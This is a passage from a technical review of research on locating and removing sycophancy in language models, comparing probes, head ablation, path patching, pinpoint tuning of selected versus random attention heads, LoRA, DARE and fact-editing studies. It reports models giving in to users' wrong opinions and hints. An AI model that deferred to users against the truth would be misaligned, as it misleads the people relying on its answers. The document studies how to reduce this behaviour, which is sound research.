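Before and after training the models against sycophancy, Pandey tested whether a probe trained to tell wrong user opinions from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones. The probe's AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes are within the ±0.05 margin Pandey set in advance, and the sham training changed the scores by at most 0.002. Pandey concludes that training against sycophancy reduces the behaviour but leaves the model's error signal in place.

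The result supports that conclusion as far as the signal goes. It is much weaker evidence about *where* the training acted, for several reasons:

- The probe read the residual stream, which contains the summed output of all earlier components, so it can't show whether any particular head changed.
- The training updated the query and value matrices and nothing else. The reduction in sycophancy must therefore have started with changes to where heads attend or what they carry over, and the shared heads may well have been among those that changed.
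- AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores are ordered. Training could have weakened the signal without affecting it, provided that the noise shrank as well.

The overlap between rankings also can't be used to identify which weights make one published model more sycophantic than another, because it stays about the same even when sycophancy changes greatly. Sycophancy was 39% in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. The number of top heads common to both tasks fell only from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72. Zephyr-7B, a preference-trained relative of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, and the agreement between rankings again hardly changed.

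A more direct test would start with the trained model and restore the original weights of only the shared heads. If sycophancy returned, the training must have relied on those heads. Restoring an equal number of random heads would be the control. A developer would also want to keep the error signal, since the aim is for the model to act on it.

### When heads compensate for one another

Ablating heads one at a time can understate a head's importance when another head compensates for its removal. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of agreeing, and head B adds 1.5 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the difference by only 0.5, and removing B has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 2. A ranking by single ablations would place A below a head that contributes 0.8 and has no backup.

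Path patching would give A its full value of 2, because it freezes the other attention heads, so B can't respond. The two methods can therefore rank the same heads differently even when both work as intended.

Compensation of this kind does occur in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data. They compared each head's direct effect on the output with how much the output changed when they ablated the head. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, though a small effect usually remained.

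Ablation stopped working in the largest models. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed sycophancy by +3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17). In Llama-3.3-70B the change was +3 points. Yet patching in the shared heads' outputs from the correct-opinion prompts closed about 13% of the gap between the two conditions in both models, while patching random heads closed almost none of it. Pandey infers that the shared heads are sufficient to shift the answer but not necessary, because other heads carry the same signal.

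That is plausible, but Pandey didn't check whether other heads changed their outputs after the ablation. The ablated set was also relatively small. The square-root rule selects a smaller share of heads in a larger model, so the ablation removed 1.1% of heads in Llama-3.1-70B but 6.3% in Gemma-2-2B.

Pandey also attributes the null result for Llama-3.3-70B to its low starting rate of 3.5%. This is unconvincing, because a low rate leaves room for an increase, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 27 points. Zeroing the shared heads in the same model also moved the logits by 4.60. The null result may therefore come from replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, or from counting changed answers instead of measuring logits.

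### Three modes of agreement

A different kind of ranking looks for heads that are specific to one variety of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, define three modes, loosely based on personality research:

- *Passive affiliative*: agreeing to keep a relationship warm and harmonious.
- *Strategic ingratiation*: agreeing and flattering to win approval or some other reward.
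- *Defensive conflict-avoidant*: agreeing to escape an argument or a backlash.

The study tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 descriptions of social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. A system prompt told the model to play a person with one of these motives or a neutral person. The study therefore concerns role-play. Most of the situations also have no answer key, unlike the stated-opinion and pushback tests.

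The three modes produced similar text. A language model asked to identify the persona behind a reply from five options, including an anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time. Probes on the residual stream separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but this was an easy task because the system prompts were worded differently. Without any persona, on 80 new situations designed to provoke one mode or none, probes at layer 18 still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy. However, each mode had its own kind of trigger in these situations, so the probes may have detected threats, rewards and distressed friends rather than the modes themselves. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

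They then zeroed 96 heads one at a time, all 16 in each of six layers, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions changed. Twenty-six heads had at least 1.5 times as much effect in the passive affiliative mode as in the other two, strategic ingratiation and conflict avoidance. No head was specific to either of those two modes.

KL divergence has no sign either, so a large value doesn't show whether removing a head made the reply more or less sycophantic. Some of the 26 heads may also look specific to a mode only because that mode's predictions are easier to disturb. Removing any of the six heads that the paper lists in layer 22 changed the passive affiliative predictions the most, even though Jain and colleagues consider one of those heads general. Dividing each head's effect on a mode by the average effect for that mode would help to rule this out.

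The ablations show that attention patterns are a poor basis for a ranking. Head 12 in layer 26 had the largest shift in attention under all three personas, but removing it barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift happens because the residual stream already represents the persona. Head 7 in layer 30 was the most specific to the sycophantic personas by their ablation measure, but none of their six attention measures had flagged it.

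Strategic ingratiation also had the most compact representation. Adding eight directions to the residual stream of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the mode's effect, compared with 86% for the passive affiliative mode and 40% for conflict avoidance (the last two estimates are very noisy). Yet no single head was dedicated to it. A behaviour can therefore be easy to read and steer in the residual stream even though many heads jointly produce it, in which case there may be no short list of heads to tune.

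Jain and colleagues also removed heads in pairs. Zeroing heads 3 and 9 of layer 22 together gave a KL divergence of 0.032, or 1.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and they call this pair synergistic. For heads 10 and 11, the joint effect was 0.004, only 0.24 times the sum, and they call these heads redundant backups. But if two heads back each other up, removing both should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as with heads A and B above.

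Neither ratio requires the heads to interact at all. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the *square* of the change in the logits. If removing two heads changes the logits by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and neither head responds to the other's absence, then

$$\frac{\text{joint effect}}{\text{sum of separate effects}}\approx\frac{\lVert d_1+d_2\rVert^2}{\lVert d_1\rVert^2+\lVert d_2\rVert^2}$$

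This ratio is 2 if the two changes are identical, 1 if unrelated and 0 if opposite. All six pairs in the paper fall between 0.16 and 1.74. The separate effects of heads 10 and 11 add up to 0.019, so at least one exceeds 0.009, and removing both heads changed the output less than removing that head alone. The simplest explanation is that the two heads push the output in opposite directions. A ratio well above 2 would be better evidence of compensation.

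Larger groups were just as hard to predict from single ablations. In the passive affiliative mode, removing the six highest-priority heads together gave a divergence of 0.006, although their separate effects added up to 0.032. Removing ten gave 0.070, close to the sum of 0.072. Even removing ten had only 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output, and less than 2% in the other two modes. Anyone planning to train several heads at once should therefore test them as a set, as in the cumulative knockouts of path-patched heads and opinion heads.

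## Tuning selected components against tuning random ones

Patching selected heads works much better than patching random ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Patching eight selected heads in each model reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting mistakes, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Fine-tuning seems much less sensitive to which heads are chosen. When Wei Chen et al. (2024) tuned 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, they got more than four fifths of the improvement they got from tuning 64 selected heads.

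### Selected and random heads in Llama-2-13B

The training conversations came from four sets of questions on general knowledge and mathematics. In each conversation, the user doubts the assistant's first reply, and the assistant explains the correct answer before standing by that reply or apologising for it. Wei Chen et al. tuned between 8 and 64 of the heads with the largest path-patching effects. They repeated the training five times, each time with 64 heads drawn at random from the whole model.

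| Weights tuned | Accuracy before pushback | Accuracy after pushback | Confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.96% | 30.34% | 0.08% | 18.89% |
| Top 8 heads | 48.49% | 36.52% | 23.84% | 37.51% |
| Top 16 heads | 48.77% | 44.41% | 55.24% | 69.00% |
| Top 32 heads | 48.18% | 45.38% | 70.23% | 76.77% |
| Top 48 heads | 47.79% | 46.52% | 70.16% | 83.01% |
| Top 64 heads | 46.99% | 47.55% | 71.92% | 86.72% |
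| 64 random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | 49.49 ± 0.36% | 45.90 ± 1.44% | 60.11 ± 7.37% | 74.05 ± 4.73% |
| Top 64 heads and one MLP | 43.58% | 43.86% | 75.82% | 84.79% |
| All weights | 34.27% | 32.12% | 61.55% | 84.06% |

The random heads' share of the selected heads' gain is

$$\frac{60.11-0.08}{71.92-0.08}\approx 84\%\ \text{(confidence)},\qquad \frac{74.05-18.89}{86.72-18.89}\approx 81\%\ \text{(truthfulness)}$$

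A random draw would include two or three of the selected heads on average, but these can't account for the result, since tuning the top eight alone raised truthfulness only to 37.51%. The training data probably explains more of it, because every training reply rechecks the answer before giving a verdict, and any 64 heads have 168 million weights that can be trained to do the same.

Selection still seems to have helped. To judge how surprising the remaining gap is, we can treat the selected heads as one more draw and ask how far that draw lies from the other five:

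$$t=\frac{71.92-60.11}{7.37\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}}\approx 1.5$$

The same calculation for truthfulness gives about 2.4. With four degrees of freedom, a worthless ranking would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, about 22% of the time for confidence and 7% for truthfulness. So the evidence that selection improves truthfulness is suggestive, and the evidence on confidence is weak.

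Wei Chen et al. put more weight on the spread, concluding that tuning random heads gives unstable results and that only correctly chosen heads improve the model consistently. They have a point, because a developer usually wants one good model rather than a good average. A model tuned on random heads that scored one standard deviation below the mean would have a truthfulness of 69.3%, 17 points below the model tuned on selected heads.

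However, the paper reports only one result for the selected heads and no measure of spread, so we don't know how consistent their results are. Some of the variation among the random draws may be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also affect the selected heads. Showing that selection is reliable would take several runs with the selected heads, ideally with the ranking recomputed from fresh conversations each time.

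The rows for smaller sets suggest a more modest benefit. On both measures, tuning 64 random heads scores between tuning the top 16 and tuning the top 32, so ranking let Wei Chen et al. reach the same level with a quarter to a half as many heads. They did not train smaller random sets, which might have shown a bigger advantage for selection, because even a random set of 64 heads does well enough that a good ranking can improve on it only a little.

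### Accuracy over all questions

Truthfulness counts only questions that the model answered correctly at first. Over all questions, the model with 64 selected heads tuned answered 47.55% correctly after pushback, compared with 45.90% for random heads. That gap is about one standard deviation of the random draws, so selected and random heads did about equally well on final accuracy, the measure closest to what a user cares about.

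Before pushback, the model's first answers were right 49.49% of the time with random heads tuned and 46.99% with selected heads tuned, compared with 48.96% before any tuning. The random draws varied by only 0.36 points, so the same calculation gives a *t* of about 6, by far the clearest difference between the two kinds of heads. The result also fits the rest of the table, where first-answer accuracy mostly declines as more selected heads are tuned. The comparison has only one selected run against five random ones, but it is some evidence against the idea that the selected heads are safer to change.

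A fairer comparison would use two sets of heads that reduce sycophancy by similar amounts when tuned. Tuning the top 32 heads and tuning 64 random heads give similar truthfulness (76.77% and 74.05%), and the model with the random heads tuned is still slightly more accurate both before and after pushback.

We can also estimate how often each model corrected a wrong first answer. Multiplying accuracy before pushback by truthfulness gives the share of all questions on which the model was right and stayed right. For the selected heads this is 0.4699 × 0.8672, or 40.8%. Subtracting it from the 47.55% accuracy after pushback leaves 6.8% of questions on which the model moved from a wrong answer to the right one. If all these scores cover the same questions, the results are:

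| Weights tuned | Wrong first answers corrected after pushback |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| 64 random heads | 18% |
| Top 64 heads | 13% |
| All weights | 5% |

Some of the original model's corrections were probably due to chance, because a model that changes nearly every answer will sometimes switch to the right one. But the training was meant to teach the model to apologise for its mistakes as well as to defend correct answers, and all three tuned versions became much less likely to correct themselves. Part of the apparently larger gain from tuning the selected heads may therefore come from a greater tendency to keep any answer, right or wrong.

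### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DARE

Wei Chen et al. also compared pinpoint tuning with LoRA and DARE, two other ways of limiting an update. They trained LoRA's small add-on matrices once on the whole network and once on the selected heads only. DARE starts from the fully fine-tuned model, discards most of the weight changes at random and enlarges the rest.

| Method | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
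|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.08% | 18.89% | 64.24% | 33.89% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.55% | 84.06% | 60.92% | 25.32% |
| DARE | 60.38% | 84.34% | 60.96% | 26.91% |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.04% | 79.66% | 65.98% | 37.91% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.92% | 86.72% | 65.33% | 35.48% |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.33% | 86.21% | 66.72% | 36.92% |

The comparison between full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning varies more than the number and choice of weights. Pinpoint tuning ran for 240 steps instead of 120, so the model saw twice as many examples. The learning rates may also differ, because the main text gives a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both methods but the appendix gives 10⁻⁵ for pinpoint tuning. Wei Chen et al. chose each method's settings by a search, which is reasonable for finding the method that works best in practice, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing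 particular heads.

LoRA on the whole network involves no selection. Its confidence is within two points of pinpoint tuning's, but its truthfulness is 7 points lower. Wei Chen et al. conclude from this that tuning the identified heads is more effective than tuning the whole network, but LoRA also restricts the form of each update. Comparing the two LoRA runs is fairer because both use the same form of update. Restricting LoRA to the selected heads raised confidence by 16 points and truthfulness by 7. Without a third run on random heads, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the ranking and how much from leaving most of the network unchanged.

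The form of the update evidently matters a good deal. Switching from ordinary training to LoRA on the same 64 heads raised confidence by 14 points, more than the 12-point difference between selected and random heads, and left truthfulness about the same.

DARE isn't a random control, because it discards weight changes at random after full fine-tuning instead of training a random subset of weights. Wei Chen et al. discarded 98.71% of the changes, to match the number of weights changed by pinpoint tuning, and multiplied each remaining change by 1/(1 − 0.9871), or about 78. If full fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.001, DARE has a 98.71% chance of discarding that change and otherwise increases it to 0.078, so the average change is still 0.001. The sparse model therefore tends to behave like the fully tuned one, including its side effects. Wei Chen et al. infer that one must identify the relevant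 modules before tuning only part of a network, but the result shows only that thinning out an update after training doesn't undo its damage. Training a random 1.29% of the weights from the start could produce quite different results.

The row with one MLP in the earlier table has a similar problem. Adding the MLP with the largest direct effect raised confidence but cut accuracy by more than 3 points, both before and after pushback. Wei Chen et al. conclude that tuning MLPs does more damage than tuning heads. But that MLP has about 212 million weights, so adding it more than doubled the number of trained weights.

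### Were the small side effects due to selection?

Wei Chen et al. ran the random-head control only on Llama-2-13B. They measured reasoning, arithmetic, coding and the change in next-token predictions after tuning the selected heads, but not after tuning the random ones, so the small side effects may come simply from tuning about 1% of the weights, as LoRA's scores suggest.

Full fine-tuning harmed the Qwen models less than the Llama models, and pinpoint tuning's advantage on confidence also shrank steadily as the Qwen models got larger, to 1.17 points in Qwen-72B-Chat. The advantage did not shrink this way in the Llama models, and Wei Chen et al. do not determine why.

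Even training for an unrelated purpose changed how often the model apologised. In a separate experiment, Wei Chen et al. ranked heads by their effect on arithmetic and tuned the top 64 on mathematics. Confidence under pushback rose from 0.08% to 20.07%, although truthfulness rose by only 5 points. This behaviour is apparently easy to change, so any evaluation of a ranking needs a control that receives the same amount of training.

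### Path patching after tuning

Wei Chen et al. ran path patching again on the tuned Llama-2-13B. The effects of the five strongest heads had shrunk, and the effect of head 39 in layer 16 had fallen from 3.77% to 0.64%. They conclude that pinpoint tuning works by reducing these heads' direct effects on sycophantic output.

The training data suggests another explanation. The path-patching score depends only on the first word of the reply, and in the training conversations the assistant opens with phrases such as "Sorry for any ambiguity" or "I apologize for the confusion" whether it is about to defend its answer or retract it. Once a model has learned this style, its first word no longer indicates its decision. A tuned Qwen-14B, for example, apologises for the confusion, goes over the height of K2 again and then says it is sure of its answer. The heads may therefore have less effect on the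 opening, even if they still affect the later verdict.

Repeating the patching on the models in which randomly chosen heads were tuned would help, but the paper reports no such test. Head 39's weights were frozen in those models unless the random draw included it. If the head also lost most of its effect there while frozen, the drop would be a result of the new behaviour and not evidence that training had repaired the head.

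### Pinpoint tuning for stated opinions

Mytsyk and colleagues used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model with a reward that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. They worked with SmolLM3-3B, a small model with 576 heads, and true-or-false questions accompanied by a user's opinion. Their sycophancy score is the share of answers that change when the opinion is added.

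They ranked the heads by path patching on 128 training questions, comparing each prompt with the same prompt without the opinion, and selected the top 32. They then zeroed these heads and measured how strongly the model favoured the user's wrong answer over the correct one. This "sycophantic fraction" was 0.4299, compared with 0.5925 after zeroing 32 random heads. They conclude that the ranking found heads responsible for sycophancy, not just heads that matter in general. The difference is encouraging, but they describe only one random set and don't give the fraction for the intact model, so it is unclear how much either ablation changed it.

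Mytsyk and colleagues zeroed the random heads but did not train them. The closest comparison they trained is a model with LoRA on all heads, using the same 1,600 examples. They tested both models on the same 100 questions under two system prompts. Under the familiar prompt, which was used in training, the model only has to give an answer. Under the unfamiliar one, it also has to predict what percentage of people would answer "true".

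| System prompt | Measure | Before tuning | Selected heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Sycophancy | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Familiar | Accuracy without opinion | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Familiar | Accuracy with opinion | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| Unfamiliar | Sycophancy | 26.6% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Accuracy without opinion | 91% | 76% | 97% |
| Unfamiliar | Accuracy with opinion | 73% | 61% | 95% |

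Both methods removed nearly all the sycophancy under the familiar prompt. Under the unfamiliar one, the improvement from tuning the selected heads could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), and accuracy fell by 15 points even when the user gave no opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that tuning only 32 heads on a single format teaches behaviour that doesn't carry over to other formats.

That may be right, but the two runs differed in other ways. The selected-head run trained only the query and output matrices, at twice the learning rate of the all-head run. At the first checkpoint, the model with only selected heads tuned gave usable answers both with and without the opinion on just 37 of 100 validation questions, compared with 92 for the model with all heads tuned. Each method was run once, with one random seed. Tuning 32 random heads with the same settings would show whether the poor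 transfer came from the ranking, from tuning so few heads or from the high learning rate.

The result is evidence against assuming that a small update is safe. Wei Chen et al. found almost no loss of ability after tuning about 4% of the heads, while Mytsyk and colleagues found a large loss after tuning 5.6%. Mytsyk's group detected the loss only because they changed the instructions.

### Weights that change during ordinary training

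If training built sycophancy into a few heads, restoring those heads' earlier weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues tried this by copying the selected heads' query and output matrices from a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, into the assistant model developed from it. The assistant gave in to hints about as often as before.

The method can detect such changes in principle, since copying the early layers in the opposite direction, from a fine-tuned model into its base model, made the base model give in more. But the test covers only some of the weights, and the copied heads still receive their input from the assistant's other layers. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the difference between the models isn't in these heads' query and output matrices, the same two kinds of matrix that Wei Chen et al. tuned in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

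Another experiment points to earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made both models more responsive to hints. They ran each version with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first layer containing a head that mainly attends to the suggested option. For hints like "I think the answer is B", this moved each version's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

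None of 20 random sets of six layers in either model moved the model as much as 30% of the way, but these sets excluded the layers with the most important heads. In an earlier round of controls on Tulu, random sets that included the layer with its main output head moved the model 63% to 74% of the way, so a swap can also work outside the middle layers.

This is consistent with the selected heads passing on the hint's influence while training mostly changes what reaches them. Patching would then rank those heads highly even if their own weights had hardly changed. The result doesn't show that the middle layers are the best place to *reduce* sycophancy, because swapping attention patterns is different from training, and Gupta and colleagues didn't fine-tune those layers alone. But the six layers would be a sensible alternative to test against the top-ranked heads.

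### Designing a fair control

Wei Chen et al. drew their random heads from the whole model, so the selected heads' remaining advantage could come from their layers alone. Comparing the selected heads with random sets from the same layers would be a stricter test of whether the ranking helps. Adding a second group of random sets from the whole model would show how much the choice of layer contributes.

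Each set of heads needs its own learning rate search, with the same number of attempts and on questions not used in the final test. A rate that suits the selected heads may be too low or too high for the random ones, and using it for every set would make the ranking look better than it is. The same applies to the number of training steps.

Five random draws are too few, because the selected heads would beat all five by luck one time in six even if the ranking were worthless. With 19 draws, that chance falls to one in 20. But more draws do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from training the selected heads only once. If results for the selected heads vary between runs as much as the random draws did on confidence, the standard error of the difference falls only from 8.1 points with five draws to 7.6 with twenty. Training the selected heads several times with different random seeds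 would show how much of the variation is unrelated to the choice of heads.

Tuning the lowest-ranked heads is a useful separate test. If a ranking measures how useful a head is to train, heads with almost no patching effect should do worse than random ones, and random ones should do worse than the top-ranked heads. If the lowest-ranked heads do as well as random ones, the ranking may still identify a few unusually good heads, but it is little help in choosing among the rest. If they do as well as the selected heads, there is no reason to rank heads.

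A ranking made before training may also become outdated as the model changes. Hang Chen, Hongyang Chen and colleagues argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) that this often happens in other tasks. In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), Hang Chen, Zhu and Wang try to predict the later ranking from a short trial run on 1% of the training data. Comparing a set of heads chosen that way with the others would take little extra compute.

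Every set of components should get the same tests for side effects, including general knowledge, arithmetic, coding and the change in ordinary next-token predictions. The sets should be compared at the same level of sycophancy, since a model that has changed less will usually have fewer side effects. Truthfulness should be measured on questions that all the models answered correctly at first, because otherwise each model is tested on different questions. The tests should also include cases where the model's first answer was wrong, to check whether it accepts correction, and system prompts that differ from those used in training.

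No published sycophancy study seems to meet all these conditions, and Wei Chen et al.'s seems to be the only one that trained randomly chosen components. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for small models. Mytsyk and colleagues' pinpoint tuning run took 112 seconds of training to reach the version they kept. At that rate, training 20 random selections of components at five learning rates each would take a little over three hours.

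## Whether localization predicts the best place to edit in other tasks

Researchers have tested the link between localization and training more often in other tasks, especially changing or removing facts. The best-known test, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found that knowing which layers carry a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

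Hase and colleagues worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model already knew, from the CounterFact dataset. Each fact comes as a short prompt, such as "Paris is located in", with a true answer and a false one.

To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer recalls the fact. It then restores the original MLP activations in a few adjacent layers (usually five) and measures how much of the true answer's probability comes back:

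$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

When given a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise lowered it to 0.001. If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 0.40, the tracing effect for that group would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%.

To edit a fact, they used ROME, which makes a small change to the output matrix of a single MLP so that the model gives the false answer. They edited each fact separately at nine layers. Their *rewrite score* is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 50%.

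Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were not easier to overwrite there, as they should have been if localization were a good guide to editing. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers.

### How much tracing adds to the choice of layer

Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score of each edit.

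| Predictors | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance in scores probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also evidence against the usual assumption that tracing shows where to edit, because many came from edits at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

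Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing predicted edit success better with other editing methods. They tried MEMIT, which spreads a similar update over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers with a limit on how much each weight could change. Across all methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

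One could object that inserting a false fact differs from finding a true one. To test this objection, Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks. The table illustrates them with a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

| Task | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer to the noised prompt more likely |
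| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

Fact erasure is the task most similar to reducing sycophancy, since it aims to suppress something the model already does, and causal tracing hardly helped predict where to edit for it. Tracing helped somewhat only in fact forcing, which uses the same noised prompt and target answer as causal tracing. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained an additional 3% of the variance in this task, compared with at most about 1.5% in the others. The improvement is statistically clear but too small to guide the choice of a layer, and fact forcing has little practical use.

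The main result also held in a second model, on a second dataset, and with a localization method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. It held for side effects on related facts too, such as whether an edit about Paris changes the model's answer about Marseille.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. An edit to a different layer can then override what those layers add to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues note that this is still surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it.

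### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how the place where a behaviour arises can differ from the places where training can change it:

$$y=w_1x+w_2x,\qquad w_1=1,\quad w_2=0$$

Setting $w_1$ to zero changes the output from $x$ to 0, while setting $w_2$ to zero changes nothing. Ablation therefore assigns the whole behaviour to $w_1$.

Now suppose we want the output to be 0 when $x=1$, and train with the loss $L=\tfrac12y^2$. The two gradients are equal:

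$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=yx=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}$$

Both gradients are 1 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves $w_1$ to 0.9 and $w_2$ to −0.1, so the output falls to 0.8. Training only one weight also works, and takes the same number of steps whichever weight we choose.

| Weights trained | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
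| Only $w_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $w_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Ablation measures a weight's current contribution, which depends on its value. The gradient depends on the weight's input and on how the output affects the loss, and these are the same for both weights.

The three trained models give the same output but would respond differently to further changes. If we train only $w_2$, the original cause of the behaviour remains and $w_2$ cancels it. Anything that pushes $w_2$ back towards zero will bring the behaviour back.

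### What breaks the symmetry in a transformer

Heads add to the residual stream much as the two weights add to $y$, but several features of a real transformer make some heads easier to train than others.

Heads receive different information. If the inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead of a shared $x$, the gradients are $yx_1$ and $yx_2$, so training doesn't change a weight whose input is zero. Similarly, a head that doesn't attend to the user's objection can't learn to respond to it unless training also changes where the head attends.

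Depth matters for a related reason. An early head can't use an answer that later layers compute, and a head in the last layer can't change what earlier heads retrieve.

The size of a head's weights matters too. If we represent its value and output matrices by two numbers, $v$ and $o$, the head contributes $vox$ for input $x$. Each number's gradient is then proportional to the other number. If one head has $v=o=1$ and another has $v=o=0.1$, the first step of ordinary gradient descent changes the first head's contribution about 100 times as much, or about 10 times as much with Adam. If both numbers were zero, both gradients would be zero and the head would never learn. But a head that plays no part in sycophancy usually does something else, so its matrices are unlikely to be tiny.

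Side effects come from those other functions. Suppose the unwanted behaviour appears when $x_1=x_2=1$, while ordinary prompts have $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. Training only $w_1$ removes the behaviour without changing the output on ordinary prompts. Training only $w_2$ also removes it, but changes the output on ordinary prompts from 0 to −1. If ordinary prompts had $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ instead, $w_1$, the weight identified by ablation, would be the worse one to train. Testing only the unwanted behaviour would not reveal this difference.

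### Optimized edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied how closely real attention heads resemble the two weights, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They chose 16 of the model's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy, as in Inference-Time Intervention, and compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads.

With the usual steering vectors, localization looked successful. Steering the selected heads made answers much more truthful and informative than steering random heads (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head with low probe accuracy may get a noisy vector, in which case the test is weak evidence of what a better edit to that head could do.

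Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. In each layer, the trained edit changes the residual stream from $r$ to

$$r+\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{h\in S}W_h b_h$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads in that layer, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and $b_h$ is a learned vector for that head. The learned vector $a$ sets the strength of the edit according to $o$, the combined output of the layer's heads.

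Trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but trained edits at random heads were often just as good. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. This shows that no single head is *the* location of truthfulness. But the other 19 heads did not do as well, so location seems to have mattered when the edit was small enough, though probe accuracy did not predict which heads would work.

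The single-head result may also explain why larger random sets do so well. If 5 in 24 heads are good enough alone, the chance that a random set of 16 contains at least one of them is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16}\approx 98\%$$

If something similar is true of sycophancy, a random set of 64 heads would almost always include several good ones, which is another reason to compare smaller sets.

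The control has one weakness. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads an edit could write through, but not which heads it could read from, since $o$ includes every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore respond to information in a probe-selected head in the same layer. Pinpoint tuning doesn't allow this, because each tuned head can use only its own attention. The result is strong evidence that many heads can deliver a change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that they all have the information to determine when it is needed.

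### Heads learned for the task and heads borrowed from another

The results for LoFiT, which adjusts the heads with the largest trained scaling factors, are more favourable to selecting heads. The table gives Yin and colleagues' results for each task, averaged over three models. The last column shows how much of LoFiT's improvement remained when they trained offset vectors for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

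| Task | No training | Random heads | Probe-selected heads | LoFiT heads | Share of gain with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 78% |
| MQuAKE (reasoning from altered facts) | 22.5% | 68.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 90% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 63.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 98% |

Selecting heads helped most on TruthfulQA, but the benefit varied between models. Tuning the heads LoFiT selected beat tuning random heads by 11.5 points in Llama 2-7B and by 2.4 points in Llama 2-13B.

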